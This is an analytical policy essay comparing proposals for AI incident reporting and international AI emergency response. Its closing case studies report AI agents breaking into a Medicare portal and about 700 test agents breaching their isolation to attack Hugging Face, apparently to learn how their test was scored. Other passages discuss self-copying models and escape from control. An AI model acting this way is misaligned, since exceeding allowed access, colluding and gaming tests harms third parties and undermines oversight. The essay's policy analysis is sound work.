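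Zhang and colleagues describe a minor episode in early 2026 that gives some idea of how quickly the Chinese authorities can issue a warning. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent (a program that uses a model to carry out tasks by itself), had spread widely through technology companies and local governments. In February, the industry ministry cautioned through its vulnerability database that the agent could carry out unauthorised operations. In March, the national computer emergency team warned that it might misunderstand instructions and delete emails and core production data, and regulators restricted its use at state-owned companies and government agencies. Officials would find it much harder to issue such a warning about a model that only its developer had seen than about OpenClaw, which anyone could download and inspect.

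### Can developers' own policies provide the early warning?

Zhang and colleagues want to fill part of the gap with frontier safety policies. A developer with such a policy commits in advance to test its models for certain dangerous capabilities and to add specified safeguards if a model reaches a given threshold. Companies write these policies themselves, and the thresholds are the kind of tripwires the Venice scientists asked for.

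The paper places these policies in the first two phases of the Chinese scheme. Writing a policy belongs to prevention and preparedness, because the developer chooses its safeguards before it needs them. Regular testing belongs to monitoring and early warning. The paper compares this testing to China's earthquake detection network, because the tests should show that a model is approaching a dangerous level before anyone has used it to do harm.

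The practical proposal is a modest addition to China's existing rules. Chinese developers must already register certain public-facing models and pass a security assessment before release, and a national standard lists 31 risks for them to check. The proposal would add a frontier safety policy to the required documents and tests for catastrophic risks to the assessment. The Shanghai AI Laboratory already has a set of such tests. The committee that wrote the standard has also considered some of these risks before, since an early draft told developers to pay attention to models that copy themselves, write malware or help make biological or chemical weapons. The best argument for the plan is that the regulator would be extending an assessment it already conducts. But the assessment comes before public release, so it could miss a model that a company uses only internally.

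The paper compares its subject to fire-resistant building codes, not fire escapes, and leaves response and recovery mostly to other measures. It acknowledges that tests find only the dangers somebody thought to test for, that companies that assess themselves may underreport, and that government rules may become rigid.

The record so far gives some reason to worry about voluntary policies. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. By December 2025, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. In February 2026, the US developer Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing collective action problems. The paper concludes that the law should require these policies. A legal requirement would deal with companies that never write one, but regulators would still have to judge whether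 the thresholds were any good.

Whom the company tells also matters for an international alert. In the version of its policy that Zhang and colleagues quote, Anthropic commits to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" about models that need more than its basic level of security. Google DeepMind's policy refers to "appropriate government authorities". The governments of Kenya and Indonesia, for example, could not count on hearing from either company.

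### The US proposal: report within a day

The most detailed American design comes from Alejandro Ortega of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), he proposes a three-phase legal duty to report and defends each phase by citing existing US rules for nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-science research. He chose these fields because an accident or attack in any of them could quickly kill thousands of people. In March 2025, he thought that AI systems did not yet pose such a threat but might within a few years.

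In the preparatory phase, a developer writes a "national security case" before releasing a frontier model. In this safety case, the developer uses test results to argue that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, such as helping a novice carry out a cyberattack on the electricity grid. An incident is any event that weakens a claim in that argument. If the developer has claimed that users can't get around the model's safeguards and somebody does, the developer must report it even if no harm followed.

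This definition lets staff check a document instead of answering a vague question about what might plausibly happen. It also covers near misses, as the nuclear rules do. In 2024, the operator of a Connecticut plant told the regulator that a secondary containment structure had been out of action for eight hours, though there was no sign of a meltdown. The definition's weakness is that a developer that claims less will have less to report. Ortega recognizes this and suggests that the agency review each case before release and require some broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

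**Notification and containment.** A developer that discovers an incident must tell a government agency at once, and within 24 hours at the latest. Both sides have named contacts, and the agency monitors a telephone line or an email address at all hours. The first notice describes the events leading up to the incident, its effects and the developer's response. The agency can start work even if the developer doesn't yet understand the cause.

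Ortega cites strong precedents for the deadline. Airlines must notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident. Laboratories have 24 hours to tell the National Institutes of Health that an organism has escaped containment, and nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on its severity.

The agency then leads containment where needed, bringing in companies and other parts of government. After an attack on the grid, it might coordinate the power companies and the agencies that can help restore supply. The precedents for containment are less convincing. Ortega cites the closure of US airspace within an hour of the first plane hitting the World Trade Center, the partial evacuation around Three Mile Island some 56 hours after the accident, and Singapore's quarantines during SARS. These examples show that governments can act, sometimes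 quickly. But several kinds of officials made these decisions, and Ortega doesn't show that a company's notice prompted any of them. Even copying the reporting rules exactly wouldn't ensure that a government has anyone able to contain an AI incident.

Once the danger has passed, the agency may investigate the cause, with access to the developer's records and some access to the model's internals. It can then order every relevant developer to fix the same weakness. US regulators did something similar after two earlier disasters. They stationed at least two inspectors at every nuclear plant after Three Mile Island, and required reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Ortega leaves open whether an agency would have the technical skill to investigate an AI model.

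He imagines a case in which somebody uses a model to write deceptive emails to electricity grid employees. The developer discovers this and calls the agency six hours later. The agency warns the grid and passes details of the attacker to the police. Nearly three weeks later, it starts an investigation, finds the trick that got past the model's safeguards, and orders other developers to test for it. Nobody warns a foreign grid, though the same trick might work just as well there.

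The proposal covers only models that the public can use, so a model that went wrong inside the company before release would not trigger a report. Ortega notes that the proposal could extend to internal use. He leaves aside models whose weights anyone can download, for which there may be no single company able to report.

Two US states have enacted narrower reporting duties. According to Zhang and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large developers since January 2026 to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require reports of safety incidents within 72 hours. Both laws send these reports to the state government, which has no foreign ministry through which to warn other countries.

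### The EU's deadlines

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets reporting deadlines by type of harm. According to Zhang and colleagues, a developer has two days to report an incident that causes "serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure" and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, with graduated deadlines for other harms. The Code is voluntary, but developers of models the EU considers a systemic risk can use it to show that they meet their binding duties under the AI Act. Those that don't sign must show this another way.

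Two days is a long time during a blackout. The authorities would know about the outage within minutes, but the developer might be the only one who knew that its model had contributed. Officials in another country where people use the same model would urgently want that information.

The Code also establishes that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make it easier for a company's lawyers to approve a quick report while the facts are still uncertain, though investigators could presumably still find fault with what the company did. The principle applies only to the company, so it doesn't help a government that worries about embarrassment or lost trade if it passes the report on.

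Besides incident reports, the Code asks developers to define tiers of risk based on what their models can do, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when a model will reach it. This could give officials months to prepare, if the estimates are accurate.

### Containing a system that nobody controls

In 2025 RAND, a US research organisation, published *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Events*, a report by Elika Somani and colleagues that sets out protocols for detection, escalation and containment. Zhang and colleagues note that it was written for Western institutions, but they borrow two of its measures for China. Companies that rent out computing power could watch their data centres for signs that an AI system is copying itself without permission. In an emergency, they could cut off the system's access to the hardware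 it needs to spread.

These companies may notice something that the developer can't, because the developer can't observe a copy running on someone else's machines. A country that hosts large data centres therefore has a role in an AI alert even if it builds no frontier models. It would need a rule on when data centre operators must report and an official who can order them to disconnect a customer. China's cybersecurity rules might cover the reporting, since a cloud company operates a network. Ortega's regime puts the duty to report on developers, although he says that reports from customers and other companies may also be needed.

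### From one government to another

The table compares how soon the first report is due under each arrangement and which part of an alert system it could supply.

| Arrangement | First report due | What it could supply |
|---|---|---|
| China's public health law | 2 hours, from hospitals and laboratories | A working model of national reporting, for outbreaks only |
| China's cybersecurity rules | 1 to 4 hours, from network operators | Fast notice when an AI incident damages a network |
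| California's SB 53 | 24 hours, if death or serious injury is imminent | Notice to the state government |
| Ortega's US proposal | 24 hours after discovery | Notice of near misses, containment and investigation |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours, from 2027 | Notice to the state government |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity breaches | Notice by type of harm, and early estimates of risk |

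To warn others, a country first needs one national office that receives every serious AI report, whichever agency or state hears the news first. Suppose a developer in California discovers that copies of its model are running on rented servers in Ireland and Singapore, and that it can't shut them down. Because nobody has been hurt, the developer might reasonably decide that the 24-hour deadline doesn't apply. If it reports anyway, the state government has to pass the report to Washington. As Zhang and colleagues describe the two state laws, neither includes that step. China has a similar problem passing reports between ministries.

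That office would next have to decide whether the incident concerns anyone abroad. A health ministry has 48 hours to make that decision, using the four questions in Annex 2 of the International Health Regulations. The AI rules set deadlines for companies but none for the officials who receive their reports, and each set of rules uses its own criteria. Given the same facts, officials in Washington might see a cybersecurity matter to handle quietly, while officials in Singapore might want to disconnect the servers that night.

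Even if they agreed, none of these arrangements would require the first government to warn the second. Ortega's regime is purely domestic. The Chinese emergency plan mentions international cooperation only in connection with rescue teams. China's public health law does little more than encourage international exchange in one sentence. It doesn't need to do more because the IHR already require China to notify WHO, whereas AI has no equivalent international rule.

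Companies could fill some of this gap by reporting to several governments at once. If the Californian developer had signed the EU Code and the incident met its criteria, the company would report directly to European authorities, perhaps before the US government had decided what to do. Singapore would still depend on someone choosing to inform it.

The two governments would also need to agree in advance on what a warning should leave out, because they are unlikely to settle this in one night. A useful warning might include the trick that defeated the model's safeguards, and a government that distrusts the recipient will hesitate to send instructions for an attack. It could instead send only what the recipient needs to find and disconnect the copies, such as the addresses of the servers.

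There is some interest in China in building a system for countries to warn each other. A report from the World Internet Conference, which has close ties to the country's main AI regulator, proposes cross-border early warning based on shared tests. It also proposes international emergency protocols under which governments could suspend risky experiments and halt a model's deployment. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* suggests that the report could influence the regulator's thinking.

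## Who would declare an AI emergency, and what would follow?

Once governments receive an alert that something may be badly wrong with an AI system, someone has to decide whether to treat it as an international emergency and, if so, what companies and governments should do. In public health, WHO's Director-General makes that decision under a fixed procedure, but nobody has that role for AI. The fullest proposal for filling the gap comes from Jon Truby, who holds a UNESCO chair in AI law and sustainability at the National University of Singapore.

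### What would count as an AI emergency?

Truby's *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* begins with a shared definition of such an emergency, similar to that of a public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC) in the International Health Regulations (IHR).

| | PHEIC | AI emergency, as Truby defines it |
|---|---|---|
| Type of event | Extraordinary | Extraordinary |
| Source of the danger | The international spread of disease | The development, use or malfunction of AI, whether proven or only suspected |
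| Harm | A health risk to other states | A risk of severe harm across borders |
| Need for help | May require a coordinated international response | Exceeds any single country's capacity to cope |

The last row sets a higher bar for AI. The IHR require only that an outbreak may need a coordinated response, so the Director-General can declare an emergency while the affected country is still coping. Truby's wording requires that no single country can cope. If a Californian developer's runaway model turned up on servers in Ireland and Singapore, the American, Irish and Singaporean governments might all be coping at first, which is when a declaration could help them most. Truby's wording also leaves unclear whose capacity counts, since an attack that overwhelms Malta might be manageable for the United States. Governments could fix both problems by copying the IHR's wording.

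Truby argues that the definition must also cover events in which AI is only a suspected cause or one of several plausible causes, because the first signs would probably look like an ordinary outage or security failure. Card payments might stop, or ambulances might drive to the wrong addresses, and investigators might learn only later, if ever, that an AI system played a part. A government that waited for forensic proof would lose the hours when it could do the most good.

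Engineers looking at a failed payment network may not know whether AI is involved. Health officials face a milder version of this problem, because doctors treating nine patients with unexplained pneumonia know they are dealing with a disease, even though they don't know the pathogen.

A suspicion rule could cause false alarms because AI is a plausible cause of almost any digital failure. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded flights and disrupted hospitals and banks around the world. The cause was an ordinary software error, but if the same thing happened now, somebody would probably quickly suspect AI. Truby wants governments to agree on criteria for when a suspicion is credible, but he doesn't offer any.

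It would make sense for the evidence required to depend on what officials want to do. With only thin evidence, they could ask developers to check their logs, since this would do little harm if the suspicion turned out to be wrong. Shutting down a model that hospitals rely on could lead to deaths, so it would require much stronger evidence.

### A playbook for the first hours

The rest of Truby's proposal is a playbook that governments would agree on and rehearse in advance. It starts with common triggers and a basic severity scale, so that officials know when to escalate a routine incident to an international alert. Governments would also name a global coordinator who can convene them quickly, with support from technical experts, police and disaster specialists.

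The coordinator resembles the Director-General, but Truby gives the post only the job of convening people. He asks who decides that an incident has become an international emergency but doesn't fully answer. Triggers alone can't settle this. Suppose governments agree that an emergency exists when payment systems fail in three countries and AI is a credible suspect. Somebody still has to judge whether the suspicion is credible, and the government whose company built the suspected model will have reasons to say it isn't. Under the IHR, the Director-General decides such a disagreement after 48 hours. The playbook would need a similar rule with a much shorter deadline.

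Countries and companies would also need compatible reporting systems to exchange essential information "in minutes, not days". Even China's cybersecurity rules allow at least an hour for a first report, and a company's lawyers are unlikely to approve a written report in minutes. The goal is more realistic for technical data that computers can share automatically, such as the addresses of affected servers, with an explanation to follow.

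In Truby's scenario, false messages flood people's feeds and governments can't rely on their normal lines to one another. He therefore wants authenticated, analogue channels such as radio. Radio works without the internet, but anyone with a transmitter and a cloned voice could impersonate a minister on it, so governments would have to agree on codes beforehand. For messages to the public, he suggests that governments register trusted senders and prepare alert templates.

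Taiwan already has a similar system. Its government sends official text messages from a dedicated number, 111, and each message shows the agency's name and the last three digits of the recipient's own phone number. Tang (2026), Taiwan's cyber ambassador and first digital minister, described the system in a speech for the India AI Impact Summit and recommended that every country build its own. The system needs a working mobile network, so it would complement radio well.

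The last part of the playbook lists measures to contain the damage and keep essential services going. The op-ed's examples are slowing down high-risk AI services and switching critical infrastructure to manual control. Manual control requires that staff at a power company, for example, still know how to run the grid by hand, which gets less likely each year that they don't have to. Joint exercises would help to find out whether they do. Truby wants countries to practise for waves of disinformation, model failures and outages that spread between sectors.

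Each country would also name an AI emergency contact point, reachable at all hours, and check whether its emergency powers cover AI infrastructure. The contact point is the cheapest item in the plan and should probably come first. Truby's advice to move quickly to encryption that future quantum computers can't break is sensible, but it has less to do with AI emergencies than the other measures do.

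### Why the UN, and why no new agency?

Truby would put the system inside the UN without creating a new agency, because he thinks existing international law already contains the legal tools it needs. Nuclear accident treaties require quick notice when radiation could cross a border. Telecommunications agreements remove legal obstacles to using satellite equipment in a disaster, and cybercrime conventions give police forces 24-hour contact points. In his view, governments now need to agree how and when to use them.

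That seems too optimistic. The precedents show that states have accepted each part for some other danger, but a duty to report radiation doesn't cover a model that has escaped its developer's control. States would have to extend the old rules or write new ones, and some could refuse.

His reasons for choosing the UN are stronger. An AI emergency would affect countries in rival alliances, and without a common system each alliance might build its own. The UN could give technical help to countries with little AI expertise, so the burden doesn't fall on a few major powers. UN involvement would also make extraordinary measures more legitimate and place some limits on them.

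The UN has organised disaster relief in a comparable way. After the poor international response to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, humanitarian agencies divided the work into sectors such as shelter, health and telecommunications, and gave each sector a lead agency. Relief workers now know before a disaster who is in charge of each sector. This supports naming a coordinator without creating an agency. However, an AI coordinator might have to ask a company to switch off its main product, whereas relief agencies mostly help people who want their help.

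There are also practical objections to a UN system. Taiwan, where much of the world's chip manufacturing takes place, is not a UN member, so the system would start without it. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, doubt that the UN has the speed or technical capacity to keep up with AI, and point out that it generally can't override a state on technology. These objections are much stronger against giving the UN command of a response than against having it maintain a list of contacts and call meetings.

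In a second op-ed, Truby considers a more extreme case, in which an AI system far more intelligent than people escapes human control. According to the Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, he discusses how people might negotiate with such a system and who could legitimately speak for humanity. He again wants the UN to back a common plan. It would set out in advance the warning signs, the triggers for a crisis response and how to shut the system down, and it would leave communication and containment to one authorised channel. The plan would rest on existing legal principles, such as a state's duty to prevent harm to other countries.

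A single negotiating channel would stop the AI system from playing one government or company off against another. It would also give the system one target to compromise or persuade, and the first op-ed was partly about what to do when governments can't trust their usual channels. A workable plan would probably give one body authority to negotiate and give governments several independent ways to check that body's actions.

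### Lessons from three earlier crises

A playbook only helps if governments adopt it, and Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that governments will do much in ordinary times. In their March 2026 study for Chatham House, a British policy institute, they argue that the United States and China put national advantage ahead of cooperation, and that rapid progress may only become possible once a crisis makes inaction too damaging. They want governments to have draft agreements and experts ready for the short period after a crisis when states might reach an agreement.

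The study draws on three crises. In 2008, banks failed and credit froze in all the major economies at once, so governments had similar reasons to cooperate. They also understood how the trouble spread. Chatham House considers the response a success, largely because central banks, finance ministries and the G20 group of large economies already existed and could act fast. Poorer countries had to accept the resulting rules with little say in them.

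The second case is WannaCry, malicious software that encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. In May 2017 it infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Some hospital trusts shut down their own systems because central advice hadn't reached them in time. Companies and the new National Cyber Security Centre informally shared what they knew, and by the evening an independent researcher had stopped the spread by buying a domain name. Britain reorganised its cyber response afterwards, but Chatham House found little change internationally, because no institution had jurisdiction or a prepared mechanism.

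An emergency declaration can also come too late to help. The person who stopped WannaCry didn't wait for one, and a committee that took 48 hours to meet would have met after the worst was over. In fast incidents, it may matter more that technical staff can reach each other than that an official can declare an emergency.

In the third case, which bears directly on the health model, WHO declared a PHEIC over COVID-19 in January 2020, but governments responded in different ways. Sweden relied heavily on voluntary measures, while China imposed mandatory quarantines. Chatham House attributes the lack of coordination to WHO's lack of enforcement powers, disputes about where the virus came from, and governments that put national interests first. It treats the pandemic as the kind of failure that AI governance must avoid. An AI version of the PHEIC could easily have the same result, a formal alarm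 without a coordinated response.

Chatham House claims that the 2008 response succeeded because it met four conditions at once: the harm was symmetric, institutions already existed, people understood the problem, and a few officials had the authority to act. This may be right, but there are only three cases, and the other two crises differed from 2008 in so many ways that they can't show which differences mattered.

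If these are the right conditions for cooperation, AI emergencies will often fail to meet them. A serious incident will often involve an identifiable company with a home country, probably the United States or China, which other governments can blame. That would resemble the COVID-19 pandemic more than the 2008 financial crisis. Governments would be most likely to cooperate after something like a simultaneous failure at several major AI providers that hurt every large economy.

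The two proposals are also in tension over blame. Truby wants governments to act before they know whether AI was responsible. Chatham House recommends that countries investigate together and publicly attribute a crisis to its cause, because a shared account makes reform easier. A government may resist a declaration based on suspicion if it expects an accusation to follow quickly. The proposals could still be compatible if the declaration did not assign fault and a separate team investigated the cause later, as aviation investigators do after a crash.

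### Protocols that need no treaty

Chatham House recommends that states draft agreements now and hold them until a crisis makes them acceptable. The precedent is a US-led draft for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a family of industrial chemicals, under the Montreal Protocol, which was ready years before states adopted the resulting amendment in Kigali in 2016. A draft on AI would fix the main obligations in advance but let negotiators add or remove other parts depending on the sector and the type of crisis. It would use existing means of enforcement where possible.

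States would still have to sign such a draft during a crisis. An international organisation's own emergency protocol avoids that problem, because the organisation can use it whenever a crisis affects its mandate. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, already has crisis arrangements that it could extend to market shocks caused by AI. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies could write a protocol for cross-border AI incidents.

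This is probably the most practical idea in the study, because an official at either body could start on it almost immediately. But such a protocol can direct only the organisation that wrote it. The UN office could decide whom to call, how soon, and who chairs the meeting, but it couldn't order a company to disable a model or require a government to hand over evidence. The IHR at least oblige a state to respond when WHO asks about an outbreak.

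Chatham House also suggests agreeing on red lines whose breach would activate a protocol. For instance, using AI to design a biological weapon could trigger a procedure for reporting threats. This leaves less room for political delay, but a trusted judge would still have to establish that a breach had happened.

The study favours the AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, for that role. They have technical staff and agreements with the leading developers, and Chatham House wants governments to give them formal duties in a crisis. It also proposes cross-border teams of experts who could help diagnose and contain an incident. It cites WHO's use of such teams in outbreaks as a model, though it treats the wider pandemic response as a warning.

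The teams would begin among allies, perhaps through the EU, the G7, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations or the Five Eyes intelligence partnership. Such teams would be easier to arrange than a UN team because the members already share secrets. But none of these groups includes China. If a Chinese model caused the emergency, the team would study it from outside, and Beijing might not accept its findings.

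In *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026, reproduced by Singapore Law Watch), Simon Chesterman of the National University of Singapore and the computer scientist Wendy Hall want governments to start building an international AI agency now. The agency they propose would, among other things, support common standards for incident reporting and host a trusted forum for information about frontier risks. It would build on the existing network of AI institutes and wouldn't license every model.

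Wilkinson and colleagues also want institutions in place before a crisis, and none of the agency's listed tasks would give it the power to declare an emergency. The main remaining disagreement is over whether governments will create a new body without being frightened into it. If they won't, the Chatham House plan has more to offer, since it can begin with existing organisations.

### A response centre or a hotline?

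A panel at the India AI Impact Summit on 20 February 2026 discussed a more modest institution, an international incident response centre. The moderator, Eileen Donahoe, asked Mathias Cormann, secretary-general of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whether the centre should be a priority and was achievable. The OECD is a group of mostly wealthy countries that has written widely used principles for AI.

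According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* (2026), he put transparency and incident reporting first. Twenty-five organisations in nine countries had already described how they manage AI risks, using a reporting framework that grew out of the G7's Hiroshima process. The next stage would be sharing information about failures and near misses. Over time, he said, a common framework for incident reporting could develop into a response centre that coordinates alerts between governments and developers.

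Cormann's centre would not expose companies to legal or commercial penalties for reporting in good faith. This would remove a good reason for staying silent, but the centre couldn't guarantee it alone. Only national law can protect a company from regulators and lawsuits, and customers could still leave. The centre could keep reports confidential, much as WHO does with a state's first notification, and member countries could agree to change their own laws.

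Tang proposed a regional AI crisis liaison network, or "technical hotline", that would be faster to build. It would extend networks that cybersecurity teams already use, such as FIRST, which operates worldwide, and APCERT, which links trusted contacts in Asia and the Pacific. Those networks could add AI specialists or appoint separate AI contacts. Tang argued that this requires technical trust but not political alignment.

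The first call on the hotline mostly doesn't depend on political agreement. An engineer in Seoul can tell an engineer in Jakarta which servers to block without either government agreeing on anything. But a technical team would need a minister's approval for an unpopular response, such as cutting off an AI service that millions of people use. The hotline would have suited WannaCry very well, but it would be less useful in a crisis that lasted for weeks and had political causes.

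### What could officials order a company to do?

None of these plans gives international bodies direct power over AI developers, so national governments would have to give the orders. Many governments can't do this effectively. At the New Delhi panel, Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that the technology her country relies on comes from elsewhere and doesn't necessarily fall within its jurisdiction. Singapore could disconnect a server on its own territory, but it would have more trouble making a Californian company withdraw a model.

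Even a country with a substantial AI industry may lack the powers to intervene in an AI emergency. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, published a report on Britain's readiness for AI security incidents. Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* quotes its finding that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis" and relies heavily on voluntary commitments from companies. According to TIME, the report calls for powers to make technology companies share information and to restrict public access to their models in an emergency. The report's finding is evidence against Truby's view that governments already have the legal tools, at least in Britain.

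Chatham House proposes similar powers for governments generally. Officials could demand data quickly on reasonable grounds, impose temporary restrictions on a company's operations, and open international channels for help. Conditions written in advance would activate these powers automatically. This makes it harder for a minister to delay for political reasons, but a badly chosen condition could lead to restrictions on companies over a false alarm. An attacker who knew the condition could also trigger it to get a useful service taken offline.

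Carrying out a legal order also requires technical means. The study recommends that developers build in circuit breakers, which interrupt a model when it starts to produce certain dangerous outputs, and kill switches, which shut down or pause the whole system. A developer can use a kill switch on a model that runs on its own servers, but it can do little about copies that other people have downloaded. A government would have to find whoever is running those copies.

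Governments could also plan for one type of crisis at a time, because an arrangement with one purpose is easier to write and to keep within limits than a general power to intervene in AI. For example, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, interviewed 25 experts about AI-driven disinformation during emergencies. They recommend severity thresholds for deciding when to escalate such a threat, and formal arrangements for AI companies to share data with the government, according to Think Digital Partners' *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (2026).

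The table puts the same questions to the main proposals, with the health rules for comparison.

| Proposal | Who decides? | On what evidence? | What power over companies? | Who ends it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IHR | WHO's Director-General, after expert advice | State reports and other information; the cause may be unknown | None directly | The Director-General |
| Truby's playbook | Unclear; a coordinator convenes governments | Agreed triggers; a credible suspicion of AI is enough | Slowing high-risk services, through national law | Not specified |
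| Chatham House's national powers | Each government, under preset conditions | Whatever the conditions require | Demanding data and imposing temporary restrictions | Not specified |
| Cormann's response centre | Nobody; it coordinates alerts | Reports of failures and near misses | None proposed | Does not arise |
| Tang's hotline | Nobody; specialists contact one another | Technical signs of an incident | None proposed | Does not arise |

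### Could governments abuse the powers?

The networks that officials would control in an AI emergency also carry news and private messages for billions of people. A government facing large protests a week before an election could announce that foreign AI is probably behind false stories on messaging apps, slow the apps down, and tell citizens to believe only registered senders. Each step resembles something in the playbook, and under the suspicion rule the government wouldn't have to prove its claim first.

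Governments cited WHO's COVID-19 declaration in their emergency decrees, and a UN declaration about AI might similarly lend authority to national measures that nobody at the UN had recommended. Even officials with good intentions can make bad decisions under pressure. The notes of a July 2026 workshop, Social Cyber's *Navigating the AI Policy Crisis* (2026), include a warning that crisis conditions can weaken accountability and lower the quality of decisions, although the notes don't represent a consensus among participants.

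Truby recognises the danger and argues that extraordinary powers must be "lawful, proportionate, and reviewable", especially over digital networks, and that governments should put safeguards into law along with the plan. Chatham House asks for judicial limits, outside scrutiny and strict transparency. These principles are hard to object to, but they are so general that a government that wanted to abuse its powers could agree to all of them. A judge reviewing an order to slow down messaging apps would need a more specific rule, such as one stating what evidence the government must produce and by when.

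The health rules suggest two safeguards. They give governments 48 hours to explain travel bans that WHO didn't recommend. A government that restricted an AI service or a network could have to give its reasons to a court and to other states by a similar deadline. The emergency declaration could also list the measures it supports, so that a government that went further couldn't honestly claim UN backing.

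The other useful rule is that emergency measures expire unless renewed. WHO's temporary recommendations last three months at a time, but restrictions on AI services should probably lapse within days, because they can do a lot of damage in three months and the facts may change overnight. Someone would then have to justify each renewal, ideally to people who didn't make the original decision.

Deciding that an AI emergency is over could be harder than deciding that it has begun. Health officials can compare the time since the last case with the disease's incubation period. But if a model has copied itself onto rented servers, a week without activity might mean that investigators have deleted every copy, or that they have missed one that is still inactive. A government could lift restrictions on the public while continuing to search data centres, which would at least prevent an uncertain threat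 from becoming a permanent reason for emergency rule.

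## What did the AI incidents of 2026 add to the case for early warning?

In June and July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI, the US company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organisations' computer systems. One agent got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. A few weeks later, hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and datasets. Neither incident was close to an AI emergency, but both left a fairly precise record of who knew what on which day, so it is possible to estimate how much time the health rules could have saved.

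### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had given the agent an ordinary task, researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government released on 23 November. The agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. This happened between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra. Most accounts give the date as 18 June because it was still that day in universal time.

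The damage seems to have been small. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor" and said that the agent's dealings with three other Australian websites, including the Institute's, appeared entirely normal. That description understates what happened at the Institute's site if the agent was trying to get non-public data there.

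OpenAI didn't notice when its agent breached a Medicare portal in June. After the Hugging Face attack in July, it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs, and its security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that cites the company's statement, OpenAI waited after documenting the breach because it wanted to finish investigating and give agencies a detailed account. It now accepts that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

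The notice was an email to an address where members of the public can report security flaws. It arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, opened it on Friday afternoon during a daily check of the inbox. They began verifying the report on Monday. On Tuesday 15 September they confirmed the flaw, rated the incident's impact "low", informed the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's digital intelligence agency) and took the portal offline.

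The news then took four more days to reach the prime minister's office. Australia's AI Safety Institute, which had opened earlier in the year, also heard on 19 September. That afternoon a member of the responsible minister's staff had asked whether anyone had involved it, "as we will get asked when they were advised". Having an AI safety authority, as the Venice scientists recommended, evidently doesn't ensure that officials notify it promptly.

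### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face was the first to disclose the attack, on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the company published in August.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated independently and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had been taking part in a test of their cyber skills. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged messages, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Even though hundreds of agents had taken part, the developer needed a week after the attack ended to establish that its own test was the source.

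That is still much faster than the Medicare breach, which OpenAI documented after about 55 days. Nobody in Australia had noticed that breach, but Hugging Face had noticed an intruder and said so. This most likely explains the difference, because it gave OpenAI something to look for.

### Where the time went

The table divides the 98 days between the Medicare breach and 24 September, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach. The last column gives the part of the health model relevant to each delay.

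| Cause of the delay | Dates | Length | What a health-style rule could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody had noticed the breach | 18 June to 12 August | Up to 55 days | Nothing directly, though stronger national capacities might have helped Australia detect it |
| OpenAI knew but hadn't told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | Nothing, unless OpenAI had told a government |
| The email sat unopened | 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | Contact points would be reachable at all times |
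| Services Australia checked the report | 11 to 15 September | 4 days | Officials would have 48 hours to assess it |
| The news went to ministers, then to the public | 15 to 24 September | 9 days | The government would have 24 hours to notify others |

Under a duty like the one in the International Health Regulations (IHR), Australia would have had 48 hours to assess the report and 24 more to pass it on. If this period had started when the email arrived, the government would have had to warn other countries by 13 September. That is 11 days before the public announcement, out of a total of 98 days. If it had started only when someone opened the email, the deadline would have been the afternoon of the Monday when staff began their checks.

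The 24-hour duty on states could therefore have removed about a tenth of the delay. Almost all of the rest passed before anyone in the Australian government knew about the incident.

A duty on the United States might have done more, since OpenAI is an American company. If OpenAI had told Washington on 12 August, the same two deadlines would have required a warning by 15 August, 26 days before the email. But this depends on the company reporting to the government first, and the IHR don't oblige companies to do that.

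The national rules for developers would probably not have filled the gap. A breach of a statistics portal creates no imminent risk of death or serious injury, so California's 24-hour deadline wouldn't have applied. Ortega's proposed US regime would have left out an internal agent like this one. A breach rated "low" probably wouldn't count as serious under the EU's code, and any report would have gone to European authorities.

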